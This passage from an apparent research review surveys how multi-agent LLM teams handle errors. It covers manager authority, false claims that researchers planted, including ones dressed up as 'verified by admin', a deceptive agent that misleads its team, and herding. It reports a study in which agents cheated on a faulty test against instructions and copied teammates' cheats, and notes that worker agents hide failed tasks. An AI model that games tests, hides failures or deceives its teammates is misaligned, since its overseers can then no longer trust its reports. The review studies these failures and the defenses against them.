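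The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. GPT-5-nano fixed 5% of the software bugs alone and 35% in a hierarchy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a model that was unlucky on its 20 tasks when working alone will tend to look better in a team. The effect is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for the correlation between results on the same set of tasks. Teams still do significantly better on tasks where single agents also do better, but that is less surprising.

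The regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of the results that the researchers had held back. They then tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on web research. The regression predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, but it was best for none. The hierarchy scored the same as the flat team with GPT-5.2, 6 points lower with Gemini 3 Pro and 8 points higher with Gemini 3 Flash.

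### Strong workers under weak managers

Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in one hierarchy, again on web research.

| Strong and weak model | Strong manager, weak workers | Weak manager, strong workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

In all three families, teams did better when the workers, rather than the manager, had the strong model. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the pattern may not apply to other work. On the software bugs in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, a weak worker did much better under a strong manager than under a weak one. A strong manager can plan a repair from the description of the bug, but in web research it depends on the pages its workers find.

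The paper's claim that Claude models benefit from a weak manager is doubtful. In one chart, an all-Sonnet 4.5 hierarchy scores 32%, so the mixed team's 42% looks like a large improvement. A table in the appendix implies that the same hierarchy scored 43%, in which case the weak manager made no difference.

On average, the mixed hierarchies scored 12.6 points below hierarchies that used only the stronger model, while mixed flat teams scored 2 points above their single-model counterparts. The worst result, 17%, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers. This is only one configuration, but it suggests that a company that chooses a manager from a rival developer to avoid shared mistakes may get models that work badly together, even if they make different errors.

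### Changing the manager's authority

A debating team and a team with a coordinator differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, an experiment at Leiden University published in September 2026, comes much closer to isolating the effect of authority. For each of 43 gaming laptops, one flat team and one hierarchical team of agents wrote a business report using product listings and customer reviews, for a total of 86 runs.

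Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The experimenters randomly assigned GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 to these roles, and kept the same assignment for both teams' reports about a given laptop. The manager could only comment in the flat team, but in the hierarchical team it could order any worker to revise, up to twice per report.

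The two versions differed in more than the power to order revisions. The hierarchical manager read everything the team had written so far, while the flat manager read only the latest contribution. The flat team also had to work through its steps in a fixed order. These features could explain some of the difference in the teams' results.

Research on human organizations suggested that authority would make the reports clearer, because a leader pushes a group to take a position. But language models tend to give in to criticism, so research on them suggested that authority would make the reports less clear.

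The five models also scored every report from 1 to 5. On utility, which covers recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth, flat teams averaged 4.72 and hierarchical teams 4.62. The effect size d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 0.42 (p = 0.009). Flat teams also scored about 0.09 points higher on clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030). These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but the hierarchical reports used 51.5% more tokens, so they would have been less efficient even if the scores had been equal.

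### What happened when the manager ordered a revision

The flat and hierarchical reports were about equally long, but the hierarchical ones contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", or about five per thousand words instead of three. The first drafts by the hierarchical teams' writers did not differ measurably from the flat teams' reports in hedging, length or vocabulary, so revision must have added the extra hedging.

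In the 31 runs with more than one draft, the second draft contained about two more hedges per thousand words than the first. The writer typically kept 88% of the text, softened some claims and added qualifications, but did not rethink the analysis. In the 11 runs where the manager ordered no revision, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

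Each revision order was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. This does not prove that the orders caused the drop, because managers send back weak work more often. Excluding three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision and the system refused also halves the estimate. The comparison of drafts is better evidence because it follows the same report before and after revision.

The hedging was less clearly a fault. Some of the reports relied on only five customer reviews, so it was accurate to write that a hinge "may" be weak. In the supplier example, changing "delivery is confirmed" to "delivery may arrive on Friday" would correct the error by adding a hedge. The word count cannot distinguish such corrections from evasive writing. The Leiden researchers call the hedging harmful because the judges gave those reports lower scores, so their conclusion depends on how reliable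 the judges were.

The judges' scores agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.17 for clarity and 0.30 for utility (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 gave much lower scores than the other judges and slightly preferred the hierarchical reports on clarity. All five judges preferred the flat reports on utility, and this result stays significant when any one judge is left out. The clarity result loses significance if any one of three particular judges is left out.

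Two people then compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. They chose the flat report in 21 of 39 decisions (54%), about what chance would produce. One preferred it in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19. Twenty laptops are too few to detect a small effect, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the judges' verdicts. The judges are also the same five models that wrote the reports, and they may all rate cautious prose lower than human readers would.

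The experiment could not show whether authority helps to correct factual errors, because the facts were easy to copy and the reports contained almost no errors for a manager to catch. In 85 of the 86 reports, every specification matched the listing, and the one mistake was in a hierarchical report. An earlier version of the check had flagged many more apparent errors, but it had flaws such as counting graphics memory as main memory.

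In another experiment by one of the Leiden researchers, an AI manager improved human teams' performance. The problem may therefore be how a model responds to an order to revise, rather than AI managers in general.

### Studies that disagree

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) also found that flat teams do better than hierarchical ones. The study used four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. In the flat teams, agents debated and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave each subordinate instructions, read the answers and decided alone, even if the majority disagreed.

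Flat teams were 5.26 points more accurate on average. The advantage was significant for questions about common sense and strategy, but not for two tasks about social situations. Its size is uncertain because the paper's accuracies for individual models imply an average gap of about 8 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of authority from the effect of voting, because when a leader overrules the majority based on its own opinion, the team loses some of the gain that the jury theorem predicts for a vote.

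*OrgAgent* (April 2026) found the opposite on two of its three tests. Its hierarchy has three layers: executives that plan the work, a group that drafts and reviews the answer, and a final layer that puts the answer into the required form. The tests used GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | GPT-5 mini, flat / layered | GPT-OSS-120B, flat / layered | Llama 3.1 8B, flat / layered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
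| Questions on one passage, some unanswerable | 28.8 / 63.4 | 31.1 / 63.1 | 28.2 / 44.8 |
| Questions that combine several passages | 50.3 / 69.0 | 48.4 / 57.6 | 14.6 / 32.6 |
| Puzzles about long stories | 62.5 / 64.8 | 69.0 / 59.5 | 37.4 / 34.0 |

The layered teams also used 46 to 79% fewer tokens than the flat ones, whereas the hierarchy in Leiden used more. This may be partly because all seven members of the flat team took part in every discussion, while the layered team could call on fewer.

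Layered teams were more likely than flat teams to admit ignorance. When the passage did not contain the answer, flat teams said so in at most 3% of cases, while layered teams did so in 14 to 40%, depending on the model and settings. This is a useful improvement because worker agents often hide that they could not complete a task, but the layered teams still made up an answer most of the time.

Some of the gain may come from formatting instead of review. The first two tests measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one. If the expected answer is "1066" and the agent writes "It took place in 1066", only one of the five words matches, so the correct answer scores 33 out of 100. A layer that shortens it to "1066" would triple the score without catching any mistake. *OrgAgent* does not test its layers separately, so it is unclear how much this contributed. On the story puzzles,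 where the score is the share of correct answers, layers helped one model slightly and hurt the other two.

McEntire's *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* describes a comparison of four agent arrangements that did identical software tasks with the same computing budget. A single agent succeeded in all 28 attempts. A hierarchy failed 36% of the time, a self-organizing swarm failed 68% of the time, and a pipeline with eleven approval stages never succeeded.

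The single agent scored perfectly, so the tasks were too easy to show any benefit from a team. The pipeline's failure fits Sah and Stiglitz's analysis of long hierarchies. Even if each stage approves 90% of sound work, only 31% of it gets through eleven stages.

*The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports that coordination overhead rose from 25.5% with three agents to 69.4% with fifteen. It attributes the increase to the number of links between agents, because the overhead did not vary at all with model capability. Real measurements rarely agree so exactly, so the overhead may reflect the rules for passing messages rather than the agents' behavior.

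According to Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News, two follow-up studies added safeguards against dysfunction to the pipelines, but these did not solve the problem. They led to rejections with no factual basis and to "verification theater", meaning results that look reliable but that nobody has properly checked.

### Whether a manager needs to be able to verify

To reconcile these findings, the Leiden researchers argue that a manager with the power to order revisions is worth having when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The table groups comparisons of hierarchies and flat teams by what the manager could check the work against.

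| Task | What a manager could check | Hierarchy compared with flat team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on given passages (*OrgAgent*) | The answer against the text | 9 to 35 points better |
| Puzzles about stories (*OrgAgent*) | The reasoning, by working it out again | From 2 points better to 10 worse |
| Common sense and strategy (Muralidharan and colleagues) | Only the agents' own arguments | 6 to 16 points worse |
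| Strategic analysis of laptops (Leiden experiment) | Little beyond a few reviews | Slightly worse |
| Specifications of laptops (Leiden experiment) | Every fact against the listing | No difference, hardly any errors |
| Finance and software bugs (Kim and colleagues) | Filings and test results | 1 to 2 points better |
| Office, web, command-line and planning tasks (Kim and colleagues) | Mostly the results of actions | 3 to 5 points worse |

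The first four rows fit the proposal fairly well, but the last does not. In those tasks an agent can see whether a command ran or whether a Minecraft item exists, yet the hierarchies still did worse. A defender of the proposal could answer that a manager has to actually make the check, not just be able to. In Kim and colleagues' hierarchies, the coordinator compared and combined the workers' reasoning, but the paper does not describe it testing results. The Leiden teams also show this difference. Their critic had a tool for verifying claims, but it measured only how closely a claim resembled the source text, and a false claim can resemble its source closely, as "the supplier confirmed delivery" resembles "the supplier has not confirmed delivery".

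Some outside evidence supports checking agents' work. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that a study of more than 1,600 logs found fewer failures in systems with explicit verifiers, and that adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6%.

No study in the table keeps the task and the manager the same and changes only whether the manager can verify the team's work. The Leiden researchers suggest testing this with two versions of a team, one where a failed check triggers revisions and one where the manager's judgment does. Park and Choi's pilot came closest, since it compared a judge that read the website's files with a rule based on actual signups, but it had no flat team.

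The proposal's claim that opinions do harm is too strong. In Tanveer's pilot with olympiad problems, the reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, had no outside evidence, but it rarely rejected a correct solution, and its reviews led to more correct answers. An opinion can evidently help if it is accurate enough, particularly about correct work.

How accurate a manager has to be depends on the workers. Suppose the manager rejects 60% of faulty reports and 10% of sound ones, and the worker then repairs half of the rejected faulty reports and spoils half of the rejected sound ones. The table shows what happens to 100 reports.

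| Sound reports before review | Faulty reports repaired | Sound reports spoiled | Sound reports after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 82 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 |

The manager is equally accurate in both rows, but it helps the weaker worker and harms the stronger one. At these rates, its review has no net effect when 86% of the reports are sound before review. This could also explain why Kim and colleagues saw teams lose their advantage as single agents improved. A grounded check that never rejects sound work would help both workers, raising the totals to 86 and 96.5. Without one, review may start to do more harm than good when a company upgrades its workers but keeps the same manager.

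## Experiments that plant a false claim in an agent team

When a team makes few factual errors of its own, as with the laptop reports, researchers can plant one to see whether the team stops or spreads it. They put a known falsehood into one agent's instructions, documents or messages, then check the transcript to see which agents repeat the claim, which challenge it and whether it reaches the final output. Some also run the same task without the falsehood, because a team may get the answer wrong anyway.

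### Where the error enters and how it is worded

In *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted errors in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. The teams had three or four agents, and the paper does not name the models they ran on. Two frameworks used a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next. Two used a star, in which a manager exchanges messages with each worker, and two used a mesh, in which all agents read everything. The first agent's instructions contained a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth, even though each team included a reviewer.

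These rates partly reflect obedience, since models are supposed to trust their instructions. Comparing errors that entered at different places is more informative. In the two star-shaped teams, an error planted at the manager infected 100% of the team, while the same kind of error planted at a worker led to infection rates of only 9.7% and 15.9%. This suggests that the manager filtered out most of the workers' errors.

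The wording of the false claim mattered just as much. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final output in at most about 12% of runs in all but one setting. When they added a phrase that implied approval but gave no evidence, such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the claim got through in 85 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

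Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. Each agent that holds the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β per round, and an agent drops the claim with probability δ:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. For a mesh, the best fit was β = 0.37. At that value, an agent that reads messages from one colleague who has adopted the claim adopts it 37% of the time. An agent that reads messages from three such colleagues adopts it 75% of the time (1 − 0.63^3), even if all three got it from the same source. But the researchers fitted these values to the spread of a random codeword, so β measures how readily agents repeat text rather than how readily they believe a claim.

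The model also predicts that an error will grow at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix showing who reads whom. This test fails for a one-way chain, the structure closest to a series of managers. The value of ρ(A) is always zero in such a chain, so the test never predicts growth, yet the error reached nearly every agent in the chains.

### A record of where each claim came from

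As a defense, Xie and colleagues built software that intercepts every message, splits it into individual claims, and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender. It treats the rest as unverified, and either forwards them with a label or checks them against outside evidence. The software never counts a claim as confirmed just because an agent asserted it, which is close to the rule that Romanchuk and Bondar proposed.

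In tests on three frameworks, this defense kept the planted claim out of the final output in 89% of runs at the lightest setting and 94% at the strictest. When the agents only reviewed their own messages, the claim stayed out in 32% of runs. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens for each usable, uninfected result, compared with 12,700 for self-review.

Without the power to block claims, the software barely helped. It still screened them and used about 35,000 tokens per run, but only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any defense. A manager that notes a doubt but forwards the report anyway may offer very little protection. The 94% figure is probably optimistic for a company, because the software could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for these tasks.

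### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) measures how each agent responds to errors and calculates from this what the whole team will do, because testing every possible team would take a lot of computation. Its method, REPA, runs each task with and without a planted error and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It then estimates two quantities for each agent. Input assembly, a, is how much of a change in an earlier message shows up in what the agent reads. Response, m, is how much of a change in what the agent reads shows up in what it writes.

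These quantities multiply along a chain. Suppose someone alters the supplier's order page, which counts as a change of 1, and only the worker reads the page. The values below are invented.

| Agent | a | m | Change in its output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First manager | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 |
| Second manager | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.36 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.216 |

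If both managers also receive the altered page directly, each with an a of 0.5 for that route, the page's effect on the first manager adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.15 to the final change, and its effect on the second adds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The total is 0.741, more than three times the change without these direct routes. The managers therefore weaken an error much less when everyone reads its source than when it reaches them only through the worker.

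REPA uses matrices instead of these single numbers because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another. For example, a wrong date in an agent's input might lead it to invent a source.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on question-answering teams with six structures, running on Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-122B. Its predicted changes had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured changes, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. But REPA's predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. A designer could use REPA to learn which of two teams is more fragile, but not how much damage to expect. A large change is also not always damage, since an agent that spots the error and writes a correction changes its output too.

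An error in the input that all agents shared lowered the teams' accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

### One false witness

A single agent can do far more harm if it holds evidence that the others lack. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (August 2026) gave five agents different parts of a story about a moving object and asked where the object ended up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas puts it back in the pantry. No agent sees all three moves, but together they know enough to find the answer. In the deceptive version, Hannah invents another move, back to the bottle.

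The researchers ran 120 stories in both versions with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5 agents. When everyone was honest, at least three of the four agents other than the potential liar settled on the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, the figure fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended in agreement on the false location and half in no agreement. By the last round, 70.7% of the statements from the three agents who had not seen the final move endorsed the liar's account, and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's.

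Believing Hannah can be reasonable, because Lucas's true report that he put the turnip in the pantry does not contradict a claim that someone moved it later. As with the false supplier confirmation, the other agents could not tell from her statement whether it was true. Invented moves were the most damaging of the three kinds of lie in the study.

About 85% of the eventual gap between the honest and deceptive versions appeared before any discussion, once the agents had read each other's first statements. Discussion then made the honest teams more accurate and the deceived teams more likely to agree on the wrong place. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. The remaining agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when the witness had said nothing useful, but in only 37 when it had lied, because the honest agents kept repeating what it had said.

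Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had no evidence of their own, as is usual for higher managers. Observers who only read the discussion backed the false location in 18 stories, compared with 51 for the participants, but found the truth about as often, in 32 stories compared with 31. When the observers joined the discussion, the team became more cautious, and agreement on the false location fell by 90%, but agreement on the truth fell too.

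### Agents that give up right answers

Agents can also yield to colleagues who offer no evidence. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (September 2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions, told them how many peers had chosen a different answer, and let them answer again. These were small and medium-sized open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. When the peers were unanimously wrong, models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often as when the peers were divided.

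To block harmful changes of mind while allowing helpful ones, a system would have to know which first answers were right, because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Hu measured how well a model's confidence and internal activity indicate whether its first answer was right, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the test. In Hu's simulations, preventing groups from locking into wrong answers required a score of about 0.96.

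Groups therefore tended to end up where they started. On a test of common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus 71 to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so 0 to 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 did not help. To break this pattern, a manager needs evidence from outside the group, such as a retrieved document. Newer models may judge their own answers better, but Hu found no steady improvement with model size up to 72 billion parameters.

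### Caveats in repeated summaries

Claim laundering can also turn a cautious claim into a firm one, as when "suggests" became "has" in the papers on Iraq's mobile plants. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) tested for this by having five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B. One X-ray report said that a lung disease might explain an unusual space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase said that it did.

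Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them, but 75% when it rewrote them as newspaper reports. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The researchers then had the models paraphrase their own paraphrases. For the X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. If each sentence had the same 20% chance of being strengthened in every round, the figure after five would be 67%, so the drift slows down. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A second layer of managers may therefore add less distortion than the first, perhaps because the first has already deleted some of the hedges, such as "may".

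Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgments were closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were, although people often disagreed with each other. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that about 30% of scientific findings sounded stronger after people reported them in the media, but the tasks differ too much to show whether models or people are worse.

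*Lost Before Translation* (February 2026) describes how places, organizations and key people tend to remain when models pass texts along a chain, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers quickly disappear. A manager that condenses twenty reports into one paragraph has more reason to cut words than a model paraphrasing a sentence. But models can also add caveats, as they did in the revisions that managers ordered in the Leiden experiment. The uncertainty signal that Shi and colleagues added to handoffs could guard against both losing and adding caveats if the system stored it in a field that later agents cannot rewrite.

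### After a teammate's cheat is accepted or rejected

The standing of a piece of work can also influence what other agents do. Vaid (November 2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code could not pass, so the agents, like the Army's company commanders, faced a requirement they could not honestly meet. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

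Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. Agents could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
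| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The last row is the most troubling for agent hierarchies. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In experiments where an automated test assigned the labels, most agents copied even a rejected cheat, possibly because the rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the shared record but has not tested this.

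Warnings worked if they came early enough. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the system had accepted the cheat. If the record marked it as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. An automated test is normally a good grounded check, but here the test was faulty, and its approval carried more weight than a colleague's objection.

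Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors, one agent was planted as a cheater, and 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure. When honest agents gave warnings, 12% were. When a new problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%, so replacing an agent may remove a habit of cheating that a warning cannot.

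The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming, and copying a forbidden method is different from believing a false report.

### When reporting an error counts as making it

An agent that writes "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has repeated a false claim without accepting it. If researchers count the repetition as an error, a team that discusses a mistake will appear to have accepted it.

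This happened in a study of travel-planning teams. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that agents made more false statements when they could read all of their teammates' messages. In a later set of runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the share of facts that a model judge marked as wrong rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, then withdrew the claim that the errors had spread. Three new judges had gone through the later runs and separated what the agents asserted themselves from what they attributed to someone else. If H is the rate of each kind of statement, the change in all mentions of wrong values is the sum of two parts:

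ΔH(mentioned) = ΔH(asserted) + ΔH(attributed)

The new judges found that mentions rose by 20.0 percentage points. Attributed errors rose by 22.0 points. Asserted errors fell by 2.1 points, a change that could be due to chance. Of 50 messages from teammates exposed to the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the right destination.

The correction also has weaknesses, since it rests on only ten trials with shared messages, no person has yet checked the judges' labels, and the agents were told to point out discrepancies. Llama-3.3-70B agents did assert the wrong destination in 2 of 40 such messages.

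Other results on the spread of errors are vulnerable, to different degrees, to the same mistake of counting a mention of a false claim as an endorsement. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports that discussion among six agents amplified false claims by a factor of 1.34, or 1.08 with outside verification and less weight for unreliable agents. The paper counts false claims whether or not the agent endorsed them, so quotations could account for part of the growth. Xie and colleagues excluded claims that an agent explicitly rejected, but a neutral "the supervisor says the source has moved" could still count as adoption. Their figures for final outputs are less vulnerable. Vaid's results do not have this problem because they depend on whether cheating code passes the faulty test. Neither do those of Yan and colleagues, who counted votes and distinguished mentioning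 a statement from endorsing it.

Attributing a claim to its source protects a team only if later messages keep the attribution. A summary that shortens "the booking agent says Lisbon" to "Lisbon" turns a quotation into an assertion. *Lost Before Translation* found that quotations are among the details that disappear quickly.

### How planted errors differ from agents' own

Agents may resist errors that researchers invent more easily than errors that agents make. In Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. Tsui's models likewise caught planted errors more often than natural ones. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker may also find an invented error less convincing than the worker's own mistake.

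In other ways, planting a false claim exaggerates the danger. Yan and colleagues' false witness was determined to mislead, and the booking agent in Rodrigues's study had instructions to repeat the wrong destination in every update. A worker that has misread an order page might back down when a colleague objects. Honest mistakes also rarely come with the words "verified by admin", although a worker that claims to have read files it never opened gives its report similar false authority.

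Researchers could reduce both problems by planting false reports that agents produced in ordinary work, without ordering any agent to defend them.

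## Human groups and AI agents on the same tasks

Those experiments tested only teams of agents, so the results do not show whether people would have resisted the false claims better. Only a few studies have given people and agents the same kind of task, and most cover a single step of what an organization does, such as following earlier choices or pooling evidence.

### Music Lab with people

The largest comparison of how people and agents follow each other repeats an experiment called Music Lab. In the original experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*) showed 14,341 people a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

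The researchers divided the people who saw download counts among eight separate "worlds". Each world's counts started at zero and included only downloads by its own participants. If a song's success depended only on how much people liked it, the same songs should have won in all eight worlds, but if it depended on what the first few people happened to choose, the hits should have differed.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The weak-influence version showed download counts next to randomly arranged songs, and the strong-influence version also put the most downloaded songs at the top of the list. In both versions, the counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects were larger under strong influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

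A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), resembles the tests that plant a false claim in an agent team. Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the songs' popularity for some of the 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered.

### Music Lab with agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). The agents ran on 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had one independent world, eight with weak influence and eight with strong influence. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music, chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.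 In the influence worlds, it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

Both main measures use a song's market share, which is its share of all recommendations in a world. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares in an influence world depart from those in the independent world. If song i has share p_i with influence and q_i without it, the divergence is

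D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's market share between two influence worlds. A song with 10% of the recommendations in one world and 4% in another contributes 6 points.

On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Divergence can grow faster than market shares move, so the agents' shares did not necessarily move nine times as far. Suppose two songs each have half of the recommendations in the independent world. If influence changes the split to 60–40, D is 0.020. If it changes the split to 80–20, the shares have moved three times as far, but D is 0.193, almost ten times as high.

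The measure also changes a lot when a song that hardly anyone chose becomes a hit. Even without influence, the agents' recommendations were more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were, which left more songs with small shares. This may explain part of the gap.

The difference in unpredictability was smaller. Models that do not reason at length before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more so. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

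Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's popularity in an influence world: its market share in the independent world and its share among the influence world's first 30 participants. The table shows the correlations for people and three of the models.

| | Weak influence: independent share | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent share | Strong influence: first 30 |
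| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, later Gemma agents almost exactly reproduced the choices of the first 30, even though those choices were only weakly related to what Gemma agents chose independently. GPT-5's high correlations are less worrying, since its first 30 agents and its later ones probably made similar choices partly because they ran on the same model and had similar preferences.

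People also corrected themselves more reliably than agents did. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the independent ranking better than the first half did. Among agents under strong influence, the average change between halves was close to zero. A longer experiment might have shown some correction among agents, and a model that already follows its independent ranking closely has less room to improve.

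### How far the comparison holds

More capable models were less susceptible. The rank correlation between divergence and a general index of model ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the averages probably overstate herding among the best models of late 2026. But a company that uses cheap models for most of its agents may still see the herding found in the weaker ones.

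Hashemi and colleagues stress that the human figures are only a rough benchmark. People listened to songs, whereas agents read lyrics. People chose how many songs to try and which to download, whereas agents had to try exactly four and then make recommendations. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. Any of these differences could have changed how much participants relied on the counts. Only a new experiment that gave people the same songs and instructions as the agents could rule this out.

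The agents' tendency to follow popularity may exceed people's by more than the strong-influence figures show. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most models did not. Under strong influence, popular songs were at the top, so some of the people who appeared to follow the crowd may have picked those songs because of their position.

A choice between songs also has no right answer, so an agent that recommends a popular song has not approved anything false. It might rely more on its own judgment if it could check a claim. The closest equivalent in a hierarchy is a manager that sees how many other agents approved each report or plan before deciding which reports to open or which plan to support.

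### When each member holds part of the evidence

In a hidden-profile task, the evidence everyone shares points to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members hold. Psychologists have used such tasks since the 1980s. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 analysis of many of these studies found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unique ones, and that they found the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

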